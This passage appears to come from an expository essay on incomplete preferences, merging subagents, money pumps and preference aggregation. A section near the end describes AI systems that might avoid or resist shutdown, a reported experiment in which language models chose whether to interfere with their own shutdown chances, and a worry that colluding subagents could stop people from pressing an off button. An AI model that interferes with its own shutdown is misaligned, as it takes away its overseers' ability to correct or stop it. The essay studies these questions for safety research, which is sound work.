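| Both always drop the veto | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 26/12 | 23/12 |
| Randomised contract | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 22/12 | 25/12 |

The randomised contract raises each man's expected utility by 1/12. The exact utilities hardly matter, because the contract's only net effect is to replace a 1/12 chance of mushroom with a 1/12 chance of pepperoni, which both men prefer.

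After the draw, a single ranking describes the pair. With probability one third, John has given up his veto, and the ranking from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Otherwise, the pair still won't trade mushroom or anchovy for the other, but both toppings now rank below pepperoni and above cheese, so the ranking can treat them as tied.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works for any strongly incomplete preferences over finitely many options. Raising John's probability of giving way makes anchovy more likely and raising David's makes it less likely, so some pair of probabilities leaves anchovy's probability unchanged. They also show that acyclic preferences that are not strongly incomplete always fit a utility function. If an agent with such preferences has no preference between two options, it ranks both the same way against everything else, so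 the options form groups of ties that can be ranked in a single order. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent always has a contract available that improves on them.

### What the contract needs

Both kinds of opportunity have to arise. If the pair never started with anchovy, David's veto would never block a swap John wanted, so John would have no reason to give up his own veto.

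The two men also need similar beliefs about how often each opportunity will arise. Each gains 2 when the other gives way and loses 1 when he gives way himself, so each will sign if he expects to give way less than twice as often as the other. Suppose David thinks the two opportunities are equally common, and John thinks chances to go from mushroom to anchovy are five times as common as the other kind. Then no pair of probabilities would lead both men to sign. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that people who disagree about the future could use bets or insurance instead, but they do not show that this would always work.

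Even with shared beliefs, the men have to agree on terms. If David always gives way, both gain as long as John's probability of giving way is between 1/6 and 2/3. John takes the whole gain at 1/6, and David takes it at 2/3. If each insists on the probability that favors him, they may not reach an agreement. Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns how a group's ranking must combine its members' utilities, would not settle this dispute either.

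Someone also has to enforce the contract. If John has promised not to veto anchovy, he would do better to break his promise when anchovy is offered, and David won't sign if he expects that. Traders in a market have courts to enforce their contracts. The nearest equivalent for a single agent is to change its own decision procedure to remove the veto. Wentworth and Lorell treat contracts, commitments and self-modification as versions of the same thing, but an agent may be unable to modify itself, or may be able to undo the change later.

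A further problem is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They sign only for the sake of later offers, yet they veto any swap to a pizza they like less, even if it would lead to a better one later. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer, or a process such as evolution or machine learning, might shape a short-sighted agent in advance. This is plausible, but the argument would then be a prediction about what the designer wants rather than what the agent would do to itself, and a designer may want to keep the gaps.

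Their other reply is to make the members far-sighted throughout, so that each judges a pizza partly by what it could later be traded for. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, both men would want mushroom. But a mushroom pizza would be worth less as the time left for trading ran out, or if the men learned that few vegetarians were coming. The contract would therefore have to specify what to do in each situation, which is harder than fixing a ranking of toppings. Wentworth and Lorell leave this version for later work.

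Financial markets offer a test of this argument, since their members are real and can sign contracts. The post's alternative title for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". Most economists think that real markets have no representative agent, and Wentworth and Lorell respond that an outsider should then be able to earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. That may sometimes be true. But if contracts stay missing even among professional traders with lawyers, the more likely explanation is that finding, negotiating and enforcing them often costs more than they are worth.

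### Whether an undivided agent has the same reason

An agent with incomplete preferences need not contain subagents that can make agreements. It might still have a reason to commit itself in the same way, but this depends on how it should compare gambles.

The pizza contract improves the odds, but it never gives the pair a pizza it prefers to the one it would otherwise have had. When the contract changes the outcome, the pair gets either anchovy instead of mushroom, or pepperoni instead of anchovy, and it has no preference in either case. One can see the improvement only by adding up the probabilities.

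Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, contrast two principles that disagree about such cases. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first replaces chances of some outcomes with equal chances of outcomes the agent prefers. Statewise Maximality allows an agent to have no preference against a gamble if, in every state, the agent does not rank its outcome below the alternative's. The pizza contract replaces a chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni, so Stochastic Dominance favours signing. But keeping the vetoes never gives the pair a pizza it ranks below the one the contract would have given, so Statewise Maximality allows the pair to refuse.

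This makes no difference to the real John and David, because each compares expected utilities and the contract raises both. An undivided agent has to choose between the principles. If its preferences satisfy the independence condition, it should prefer the contract, because the two gambles differ only in that one has a 1/12 chance of pepperoni where the other has a 1/12 chance of mushroom. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument can work without subagents, provided the agent already satisfies independence, which is one of the standard conditions on preferences over gambles.

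### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid bad trades without closing the gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he discusses a money pump suggested by Ruth Chang. An agent has a Fabergé egg (A). It can swap the egg for a wedding album (B), then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar (A−). The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, and a dollar is too little to change that. It might therefore make both swaps and end up with A−, although it knew from the start that it could have kept A.

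The owner of the egg can refuse either swap without going against any preference, whereas the job candidate's preferences pushed her into every swap. Thornley proposes that the owner never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up the egg, it keeps the album when someone offers A−.

Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent go against its preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A and then faces a choice between B and C. The rule could make the agent go against its preferences only if it ruled out B, because B is worse than A, and left the agent with C, which is worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

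The rule violates Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still ahead matter. Thornley replies that how much this counts against the rule depends on the purpose of the argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* is about what rationality requires. People who worry about AI use similar arguments to predict what advanced systems will do, and the rule is an adequate answer to those predictions if a system could follow it and would have good reason to. Thornley's reply seems right about prediction. It also weakens the case for the other standard conditions, since Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

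### Sure losses and forgone gains

Thornley's rule protects the agent from ending up with something worse than it could have kept, but the contract argument is about an agent that keeps what it has and misses something better. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, a slightly better version of A. A veto committee refuses the first swap and keeps A, although it could have got A+. John and David do this whenever they refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy just before an offer of pepperoni. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent has never turned down anything better than A when it decides to keep A.

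Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes unexploitable agents from opportunistic ones. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it. Petersen proves that an agent can be opportunistic without complete preferences.

The proof builds on a choice rule from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley argues that rational preferences don't have to be complete, or even transitive, as long as no circle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference. The rule, Strong Maximality, first removes every option that is worse than some other option. It then removes any remaining option that the agent considers exactly as good as one already removed. The agent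 may choose any option that is left.

Petersen applies this rule to whole plans instead of single swaps, and adds that the agent may not switch to a plan that an earlier alternative beat. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B, followed by one further offer. The possible results are:

| Way of choosing | Last offer is A− | Last offer is A+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap or stay at random when there is no preference | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
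| Veto committee | A | A |
| Thornley's rule | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Petersen's rule | A or B | B or A+ |

When the last offer is A+, the agent has three plans, which end in A, B and A+. Petersen's rule removes the plan that ends in A because it is worse than the one that ends in A+. The agent therefore makes the first swap and then takes either B or A+.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule reaches only acceptable outcomes when it knows what will happen. The result still holds under uncertainty, even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Without the added condition, an agent that plans ahead by working backwards from its last choice, using Bradley's rule at each step, can still miss a gain because it compares options only locally.

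This refutes Wentworth and Lorell's claim that an agent must have a utility function to avoid dominated choices, which are worse than an available alternative by the agent's own preferences. Petersen traces their result to the assumption that the agent looks one step ahead and leaves its current position only for something it prefers. John and David gain from a contract, but they could also gain by comparing plans. If they judged whole plans by both men's expected utilities, and could toss a coin where necessary, then even before anyone drafted a contract they would reject the plan of keeping every veto.

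An agent that does not know what offers are coming can still make mistakes, even if its preferences are complete. Someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom will keep a mushroom pizza if she does not know that pepperoni is on its way.

### Whether the rule completes the preferences anyway

An agent that follows Petersen's rule might behave as if it had completed its preferences. In the case with A+, it always gives up A for B at the first step, although it has no preference between them. An observer who saw only that step would think it preferred B.

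The observer could test whether the agent's preferences are complete by offering other menus. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses A+ and sometimes B from a menu of A, A+ and B. If its preferences were complete, it would have to rank A+ and B equally. It would then prefer B+, a slightly improved B, to A+, and would never choose A+ from a menu of A+, B and B+. An agent with no preference ranking between A+ and either B or B+ sometimes does choose A+ from that menu. A complete ranking can therefore match this agent's choices from either menu alone, but not from both.

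In a long exchange with Petersen, Wentworth still objected that the agent picks one plan at the start and from then on acts like an agent with complete preferences that happen to fit the plan. On this view, the agent's preferences still become complete, but all at once. Petersen's essay had already addressed a similar worry with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. When the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers hay, because it could equally well have gone to the water.

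Petersen is right that following a plan does not reveal a preference for it. However, people who have to deal with the agent may care more about what it does after choosing. A mule that will kick anyone who blocks its way to the hay is a problem even if it picked the hay at random. The exchange did not settle what Wentworth came to see as the main question, which is whether such agents would still show a gap in their observable behaviour by refusing to pay to switch between options they cannot compare.

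Unexpected offers can close a gap in practice. Suppose the agent turns down pepperoni with extra cheese and takes mushroom, expecting no more offers, and is then offered ordinary pepperoni. An extended version of Petersen's rule forbids the swap, because the agent knew that it could have had a better pepperoni pizza. The agent has to keep the mushroom, as if it preferred mushroom to ordinary pepperoni.

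Petersen proves that this effect has a limit if there are no chance events. Suppose the agent can rank all the options within each group but none across groups. The number of options among which its choice remains arbitrary is then always at least the number of groups. For instance, it could still choose either the best pepperoni pizza or the best mushroom pizza. If the unexpected choice adds no new options, the rule closes no gaps. For choices that the agent does foresee, Petersen relies mainly on the argument about plans, not on a formal proof.

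### Leaving gaps on purpose

Wentworth and Lorell took up the subject because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design artificial agents that do useful work but do not resist being switched off. They end their post by warning that the contract argument would defeat this plan unless someone found a way around it.

An agent with complete preferences is rarely neutral about when it shuts down. If it is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and any small improvement to the short run gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley proved a theorem to this effect in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the theorem's other assumptions, including that the agent's preferences do not depend on which options are available and that it reasons backwards from its last choice.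 Giving up completeness may therefore not be the only way to escape the theorem.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. In his sense, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, whereas Wentworth's committee keeps what it has. The lack of preference must also persist however much either option is improved. Thornley argues that the agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. It does not matter to him whether this is rational in Gustafsson's sense, as long as engineers can build agents that do it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a different model, in which a machine learns what a person wants and each act includes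 a shutdown instruction. It requires the ranking of tasks to be independent of the ranking of being on or off.

Merging subagents would be dangerous in a system of this kind. In his exchange with Petersen, Wentworth described it as a committee in which one member always wants the off button pressed and another never does. If the two could trade, they might agree to have the agent press the button in some situations and prevent people from pressing it in others, depending on who had more to gain. Petersen replied that an agent can have a gap without containing subagents, but he thought collusion would be a major obstacle to building one out of them.

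By 2025 the dispute was also about how preferences would become complete. Thornley now accepts that his agents' preferences will be complete once the agents are in use. In practice an agent chooses between gambles over how long it will run. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. Such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. A contract between subagents that wanted short and long runs would complete the preferences differently, because it would trade a greater chance of one length for a gain in the other.

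*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that includes a question on which the two kinds of agent would choose differently. The question asks a language model to draft a mayor's speech. The model has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, which would give its draft a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a late one, which would give it a score of 9. It can spend time changing the chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5, so an agent that maximised its expected score would interfere. Thornley's agent would not, because interfering lowers the score whether the shutdown is early or late.

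The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a reward that shrinks when a model keeps choosing runs of the same length. The training questions involved no probabilities. On 500 new questions like the one about the speech, Qwen's average probability of interfering fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Interfering was the most likely answer on more than half of the questions for both models before training, but on only about 1 per cent for Qwen and none for Llama afterwards.

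These results suggest that training can produce much of the intended neutrality, and that this neutrality carries over to a kind of question the models had not seen. But each question was a single choice between stated options. Wentworth and Lorell expect the gaps to close when an agent has later trades to plan for and an opportunity to change its own preferences, and neither condition was present in these tests.

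## Combining several sets of preferences into one

If subagents agree to merge, they still have to decide what the merged agent will want. They need an aggregation rule, which turns their preferences into one ranking or one choice. What such a rule can achieve depends on the information it uses. Some rules use only the order in which each subagent ranks the options, and others also use how strongly each subagent prefers one option to another.

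### Rankings alone

Majority voting needs nothing but rankings. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, gives an example from engineering, with four designs of increasing power and three criteria for judging them:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low weight | a | b | c | d |
| Power relative to weight | c | b | d | a |
| Low cost | d | a | b | c |

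Suppose an engineer prefers one design to another whenever it does better on at least two criteria. She then prefers a to b, b to d, and d to a. Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but her combined preferences go in a circle. A trader could therefore take money from her through a series of trades, as the dean did with the job candidate.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that ordinary people are often in this position. His theory predicted circular preferences when people judge by many criteria, and he cited experiments that had found them. He concluded that in many economic situations no utility function reflects people's preferences, even approximately.

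The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his five conditions, which for subagents become:

- The rule works whatever the subagents' rankings happen to be.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- If every subagent prefers one option to another, so does the whole agent.
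- No subagent is a dictator, whose strict preferences the whole agent always shares.
- How the whole agent ranks two options depends only on how the subagents rank those two.

With at least two subagents and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. (Economists call the last one independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different condition from the one of the same name that the diner violated, and from the independence condition on gambles.)

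Arrow's proof also works when all the rankings belong to one person, although he was thinking of citizens. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to a single decision-maker in a 1986 essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. In *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019), Binder describes a person who has several identities, each with its own ranking, and has to derive one all-things-considered preference from them. Binder calls this the intra-personal aggregation problem.

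An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the conditions, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Wentworth's veto committee gives up the complete ranking. A milder concession is to require only strict preferences to be transitive, so that the whole agent may tie a with b, and b with c, but still prefer a to c. This gains little because, as Binder reports, Allan Gibbard and John Weymark showed that under Arrow's other conditions the rule must then be an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, some group of subagents decides whenever it is unanimous, and each member of the group has a veto. In Wentworth's committee, that group includes every subagent.

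The engineer could instead give up the last condition and count points. Under the Borda count, a design gets four points for each criterion on which it comes first, three for each second place, and so on. Designs a and b then get 8 points each, and c and d get 7. But if d became so heavy and expensive that it came last on every criterion, a would beat b by 10 points to 9, although nothing about a or b had changed. In elections, the Borda count also rewards dishonesty, because voters can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last. Such dishonesty is impossible with an engineer's criteria, so it matters only if the parts of an agent can plan against each other.

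The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in 1985 to applying such theorems to a single mind. According to Binder, she argued that their conditions conflict with supervenience, the principle that two options can differ in value only if they also differ in some other way. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle different rankings of the same options. But a ranks above b on cost because a is cheaper, and reversing that ranking would require changing the prices, which would make them different options. This objection is good when the parts are fixed criteria but weaker when they are appetites, since a meal can reverse an animal's ranking of the same food and water. It also doesn't help the engineer, whose circle comes from a single set of rankings.

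### Whether one mind can compare its own desires

Arrow limited his rules to rankings because he thought the strengths of different people's preferences could not be compared. He considered utility a magnitude in a person's mind and saw no sense in adding one person's to another's. The parts of one person share a mind, so his reason may not apply to them.

Even a rough comparison would be enough. Suppose each part grades every option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the whole agent ranks the options by their median grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, with an odd number of parts, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the parts have to use the grades the same way. If a lenient part calls an option "good" where a strict one would call it "acceptable", the grades carry no more usable information than rankings.

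Philosophers of science have similarly debated how scientists weigh a theory's accuracy against its simplicity and other merits. Gaertner describes how Samir Okasha treated these merits as voters and avoided Arrow's result by giving them comparable numbers. Jacob Stegenga replied that scientists can usually only rank theories on each merit, with no common scale. On that view, nobody can say how much simplicity makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

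People seem able to compare their own desires. Someone who is parched and slightly hungry rarely doubts which desire is stronger. But the feeling that thirst is stronger might be a result of weighing the two desires rather than an input to the weighing. If the only sign that thirst is stronger is that the person drinks, calling it stronger just restates the combined preference. A separate measure would be better evidence, such as how far an animal will walk for food when it isn't thirsty and for water when it isn't hungry, though this assumes that walking is equally unpleasant in both conditions.

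### Harsanyi's theorem

If each subagent's preferences over gambles can be represented by expected utility, there is a much more definite answer. The economist John Harsanyi proved it in 1955, and Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a modern statement. Suppose that the subagents and the whole agent all meet the standard conditions on preferences over the same gambles, and that the whole agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever every subagent is. Then the whole agent's utility for any gamble p is a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, plus a constant:

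V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p).

The proof starts from the fact that two gambles with the same utility for every subagent also have the same utility for the whole agent, so the whole agent's utility depends only on the subagents' utilities. A gamble with an even chance of each of two options has a utility halfway between theirs, for every subagent and for the whole agent. The function from the subagents' utilities to the whole agent's utility therefore takes midpoints to midpoints. This makes it a straight-line function, meaning a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities plus a constant.

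These assumptions allow negative weights. Pitis gives the example of a sociopath, whose preferences a group might want to reverse when everyone else is indifferent. The weights are all positive if the whole agent must also prefer one gamble to another whenever at least one subagent prefers it and none prefers the other.

The weights determine which pizza topping John and David prefer as a merged pair. With equal weights, anchovy scores 1 + 3 = 4 and mushroom scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the pair prefers anchovy. If John's utility counts three times as much as David's, mushroom wins by 7 to 6. If it counts twice as much, the two toppings tie. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so John and David would still have to bargain over them. They would also have to agree on units, since doubling all of John's utilities and halving his weight changes none of the pair's choices. Choosing weights therefore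 still involves the problem of comparing the strength of different subagents' desires.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, reach a weighted sum without assuming that the whole has preferences of its own. They consider a machine that acts for two people. Each plan is a point on a graph, with one person's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The machine can also choose between plans at random, which makes every point on the line between two plans available, so the available points form a shape with no dents. A plan is efficient if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other. Efficient plans lie on the upper right edge of the shape. At each of these points, a straight line can touch the edge with the whole shape on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights. Every efficient plan therefore maximises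 some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities.

### Cake and fairness

Critics of the weighted sum object that it protects the subagents poorly. Suppose two subagents each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A merged agent with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 gives the first subagent the whole cake, because that scores 0.51 and an even split scores 0.50. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent among all divisions of the cake, so one extra crumb could lead it to give everything to either subagent. No weights make it prefer an even split, although the two subagents might well have wanted one when they agreed to merge.

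The example depends on utility being proportional to the amount of cake. Critch and Russell use a case in which half a cake is worth 20 to each person and a whole cake is worth 30. In that case, the weighted sum favours an even split as long as each person has more than a third of the total weight.

If utility is proportional to cake, a subagent should be as happy with an even chance of a whole cake as with half of one. It might even do better with the gamble. Suppose the merged agent's budget would buy 11 slices for the subagent that is cheaper to supply or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget equally gives each an average of 5.25 slices, while spending it all on the cheaper one gives each an average of 5.5. Before they know which is cheaper, both should therefore agree to an arrangement in which one of them gets nothing.

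Each subagent has a reason to exaggerate how easily it can be satisfied, and the loser has a reason to break the agreement once it knows that it has lost. These incentives are a serious problem if the subagents can still lie or act on their own, but not if the merger replaces them with a single process that has fixed weights.

Tossing a coin for the cake seems fair, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. This follows from the independence condition on gambles. If the agent is indifferent between giving the cake to one subagent and giving it to the other, it must value a coin toss the same as either. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, therefore rejects independence. He argues that rational agents should be able to commit to values like fairness because of agreements they made earlier, or even agreements they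 would have made. For example, a rule that ranks plans by the product of the two sides' expected shares violates independence, because giving the whole cake to one side scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Pitis gives the usual argument for independence, which is that once the agent knows how a gamble has turned out, what would have happened otherwise should not affect its preferences. An agent that applied the product rule afresh at each moment would keep tossing the coin and never hand over the cake, because after each toss, handing the cake to the winning side scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.25.

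An agent can avoid this by remembering that it has already tossed the coin and sticking to the result, much as Thornley's agents stick to their plans. Defenders of independence may answer that cake after a fair toss is a different outcome from cake without one, so the agent never violated independence. But if outcomes can be redescribed this freely, independence rules out almost no behavior, just as adding hidden states at will can explain away any money pump.

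A better defence is that the subagents can make the merger fair. Every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so they can bargain over the weights, toss a coin to settle any ties, and then merge. This works if they can foresee the choices the merged agent will face. If they can't, weights that seemed fair may later give one side everything. The subagents would then have a reason to agree on a procedure instead, such as one dividing the goods and the other choosing a share, or to keep negotiating as a coalition.

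### Subagents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. When people's subjective probabilities differ, they cannot, under some further conditions, be combined into one representative probability. The economist Philippe Mongin showed this in the 1990s, according to Jackson and Yariv (2011) in a draft of *Collective Dynamic Choice*.

People can support the same plan because they hold opposite beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this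 bet to splitting the cake, which would give each of them 20.

A robot with fixed weights would not settle this bet. Since neither person cares about the colour, seeing it makes no difference to the weighted sum. The robot would split a cake of either colour, or give a cake of either colour to the same person. (At weights where two divisions tie, it could let the colour decide between them, but at least one person would still expect less than 27.)

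Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the rule that an efficient machine has to follow instead. It judges how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to the person whose beliefs predicted its observations better. After a series of observations o, it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂],

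where w₁ is the first person's original weight, P₁(o) is the probability that the first person's beliefs gave to those observations, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that the first person would now expect from the action. The terms for the second person are defined in the same way.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling them to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so Alice gets the cake.

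A smaller disagreement might not change the outcome. If Alice had thought red 60 per cent likely and Bob 40 per cent, a red cake would have moved the weights only to 0.6 and 0.4. Splitting the cake would still have scored 20, while giving it all to Alice would have scored 18. Both would have preferred the split, because a bet on the colour would have been worth only 18 to each of them.

The weights change as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, so evidence about the world changes how much each subagent's interests count. A merger between subagents with different beliefs therefore doesn't produce an agent with one fixed utility function. It can also lead to a new conflict, since a subagent that has lost its bets has little left to gain from the arrangement. Critch and Russell accept that such a contract helps only if both sides are still willing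 to honour it after the bets are settled.

It is also doubtful whether Alice and Bob should want the bet. It looks good to both only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake's likely color. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, each has an expected utility of 15 from the bet and 20 from splitting the cake. Whatever the true probability, their expected utilities add up to 30 with the bet and 40 with the split. Pitis suggests trying to reconcile their probabilities instead.

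Critch's result applies only to disagreements that remain after both sides know what the other believes and neither wants to change its mind. Such disagreements are easy to imagine between two countries that jointly own a machine, which is one of the cases Critch had in mind. They need more explanation between subagents of a single agent, which can share senses and a memory and so may resolve differences in belief more easily than separate people do.

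### Subagents with different patience

Even subagents that agree about all the facts can form an inconsistent whole if some are more patient than others. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies the value of a reward for each period of delay. Suppose one subagent has a discount factor of 0.5, another has one of 0.9, and the whole agent gives them equal weight. The agent can choose either a reward worth 10 to each subagent at date 1 or one worth 13.5 to each at date 2.

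At date 0, the reward of 10 is one period away. The impatient subagent values it at 5 and the patient one at 9, for an average of 7. The reward of 13.5 is two periods away, so they value it at 3.375 (13.5 × 0.25) and 10.935 (13.5 × 0.81), for an average of 7.155. The whole agent therefore plans to wait for the larger reward.

At date 1, the smaller reward is available immediately and is worth 10 to both subagents. The larger one is now worth 13.5 × 0.5 = 6.75 to the impatient subagent and 13.5 × 0.9 = 12.15 to the patient one, for an average of 9.45. The whole agent therefore abandons its plan and takes the smaller reward, even though the impatient subagent preferred that reward all along and the patient one still prefers the larger.

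This happens because the average gives the patient subagent more influence over decisions about the distant future, which the impatient one hardly cares about. From date 0, the whole agent multiplies a reward's value by 0.70 for the first period of delay, by about 0.76 for the second and by about 0.81 for the third. The agent is impatient about immediate rewards and more patient when both rewards are some way off, a pattern economists call present bias.

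In the published version of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) considered groups whose members share one stream of consumption, as the parts of one body must. They proved that if the members' discount factors differ at all, every way of combining their utilities is time inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator or ignores preferences that all members share. In the 2011 draft, they suggest that individuals may choose inconsistently because they combine several motives that differ in patience.

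Pitis shows how bad the result can be. An agent chooses each day between work and play. One subagent gets 0.5 from each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gets 0.3 from each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up their utilities gives:

| Plan | Total value on the first day |
| --- | --- |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |
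| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play forever | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

### Remembering the original weights

The reversal disappears if the agent does not go back to equal weights every day. Instead, it multiplies each subagent's weight by that subagent's discount factor as each period passes. In the example with the two rewards, the weights at date 1 are then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the impatient subagent and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the patient one. The comparison comes out exactly as it did at date 0:

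| When the agent compares | 10 at date 1 | 13.5 at date 2 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date 0, equal weights | 7 | 7.155 | Wait |
| Date 1, weights reset to equal | 10 | 9.45 | Take the 10 |
| Date 1, original weights carried forward | 7 | 7.155 | Wait |

The method also stops the procrastinator from putting off work. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for one more day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works. The agent has to remember how much time has passed since it set the weights. Pitis proves that no rule without memory can be consistent when subagents' discount factors may differ, and that storing one additional number per subagent is enough to make a rule consistent.

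This is consistent with Jackson and Yariv's proof because, as Millner and Heal (2016) point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, the proof assumes that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. A group can violate this assumption and still carry out all its plans, as the agent with remembered weights does.

The same point affects how to interpret laboratory evidence. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked people to choose rewards for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by the paper's definition. Millner and Heal object that participants only made one-off choices. A real test of time consistency would let the first period pass and then ask the same people whether they still wanted to follow their plan. Millner and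 Heal add that a model whose weights shift over time fits household spending data considerably better than one with a single discount factor and fixed weights.

With remembered weights, the impatient subagent's share of the total weight falls from half to about 0.3 per cent after ten periods. Millner and Heal defend this with the example of twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, who each receive half of an inheritance at the age of 60. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. A planner who reset the weights ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share of the enjoyment.

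Pitis is less comfortable with remembered weights, because they let the agent's preferences on the first day govern all its later choices, even if its preferences change. He proposes a compromise in which the agent moves the weights part of the way back towards their current starting values at each step, so that later preferences also have an influence. In one simulation, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day off. With one setting of the compromise, it plays on the first day, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. By the standards of the first day, this is worth 3.105, only slightly less than the 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

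Whether an agent ought to keep its old weights depends partly on whether the parties are still the same. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that finds oil, where each generation decides how much to extract. Earlier generations are no longer there to insist on the original weights, so each new one will probably weigh its members' opinions afresh. The parts of a single agent resemble the twins if the impatient part that wants to play today is the same party that played yesterday. But if each day's self is a new party, it has no obvious reason to accept less influence because an earlier self got to play.

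## Conflict between an agent's present and future selves

Economists have long treated a person's present and future selves as separate parties. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, compared a person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the oldest brother divides up the income and then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Each brother cares about all of them, but not equally. The brother in charge may therefore put the money into a trust that nobody can undo, or spend freely on his favourites while he still can.

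Selves at different dates do not have to disagree. Whether they do depends largely on how the person discounts delayed rewards.

### Why a constant discount rate keeps plans stable

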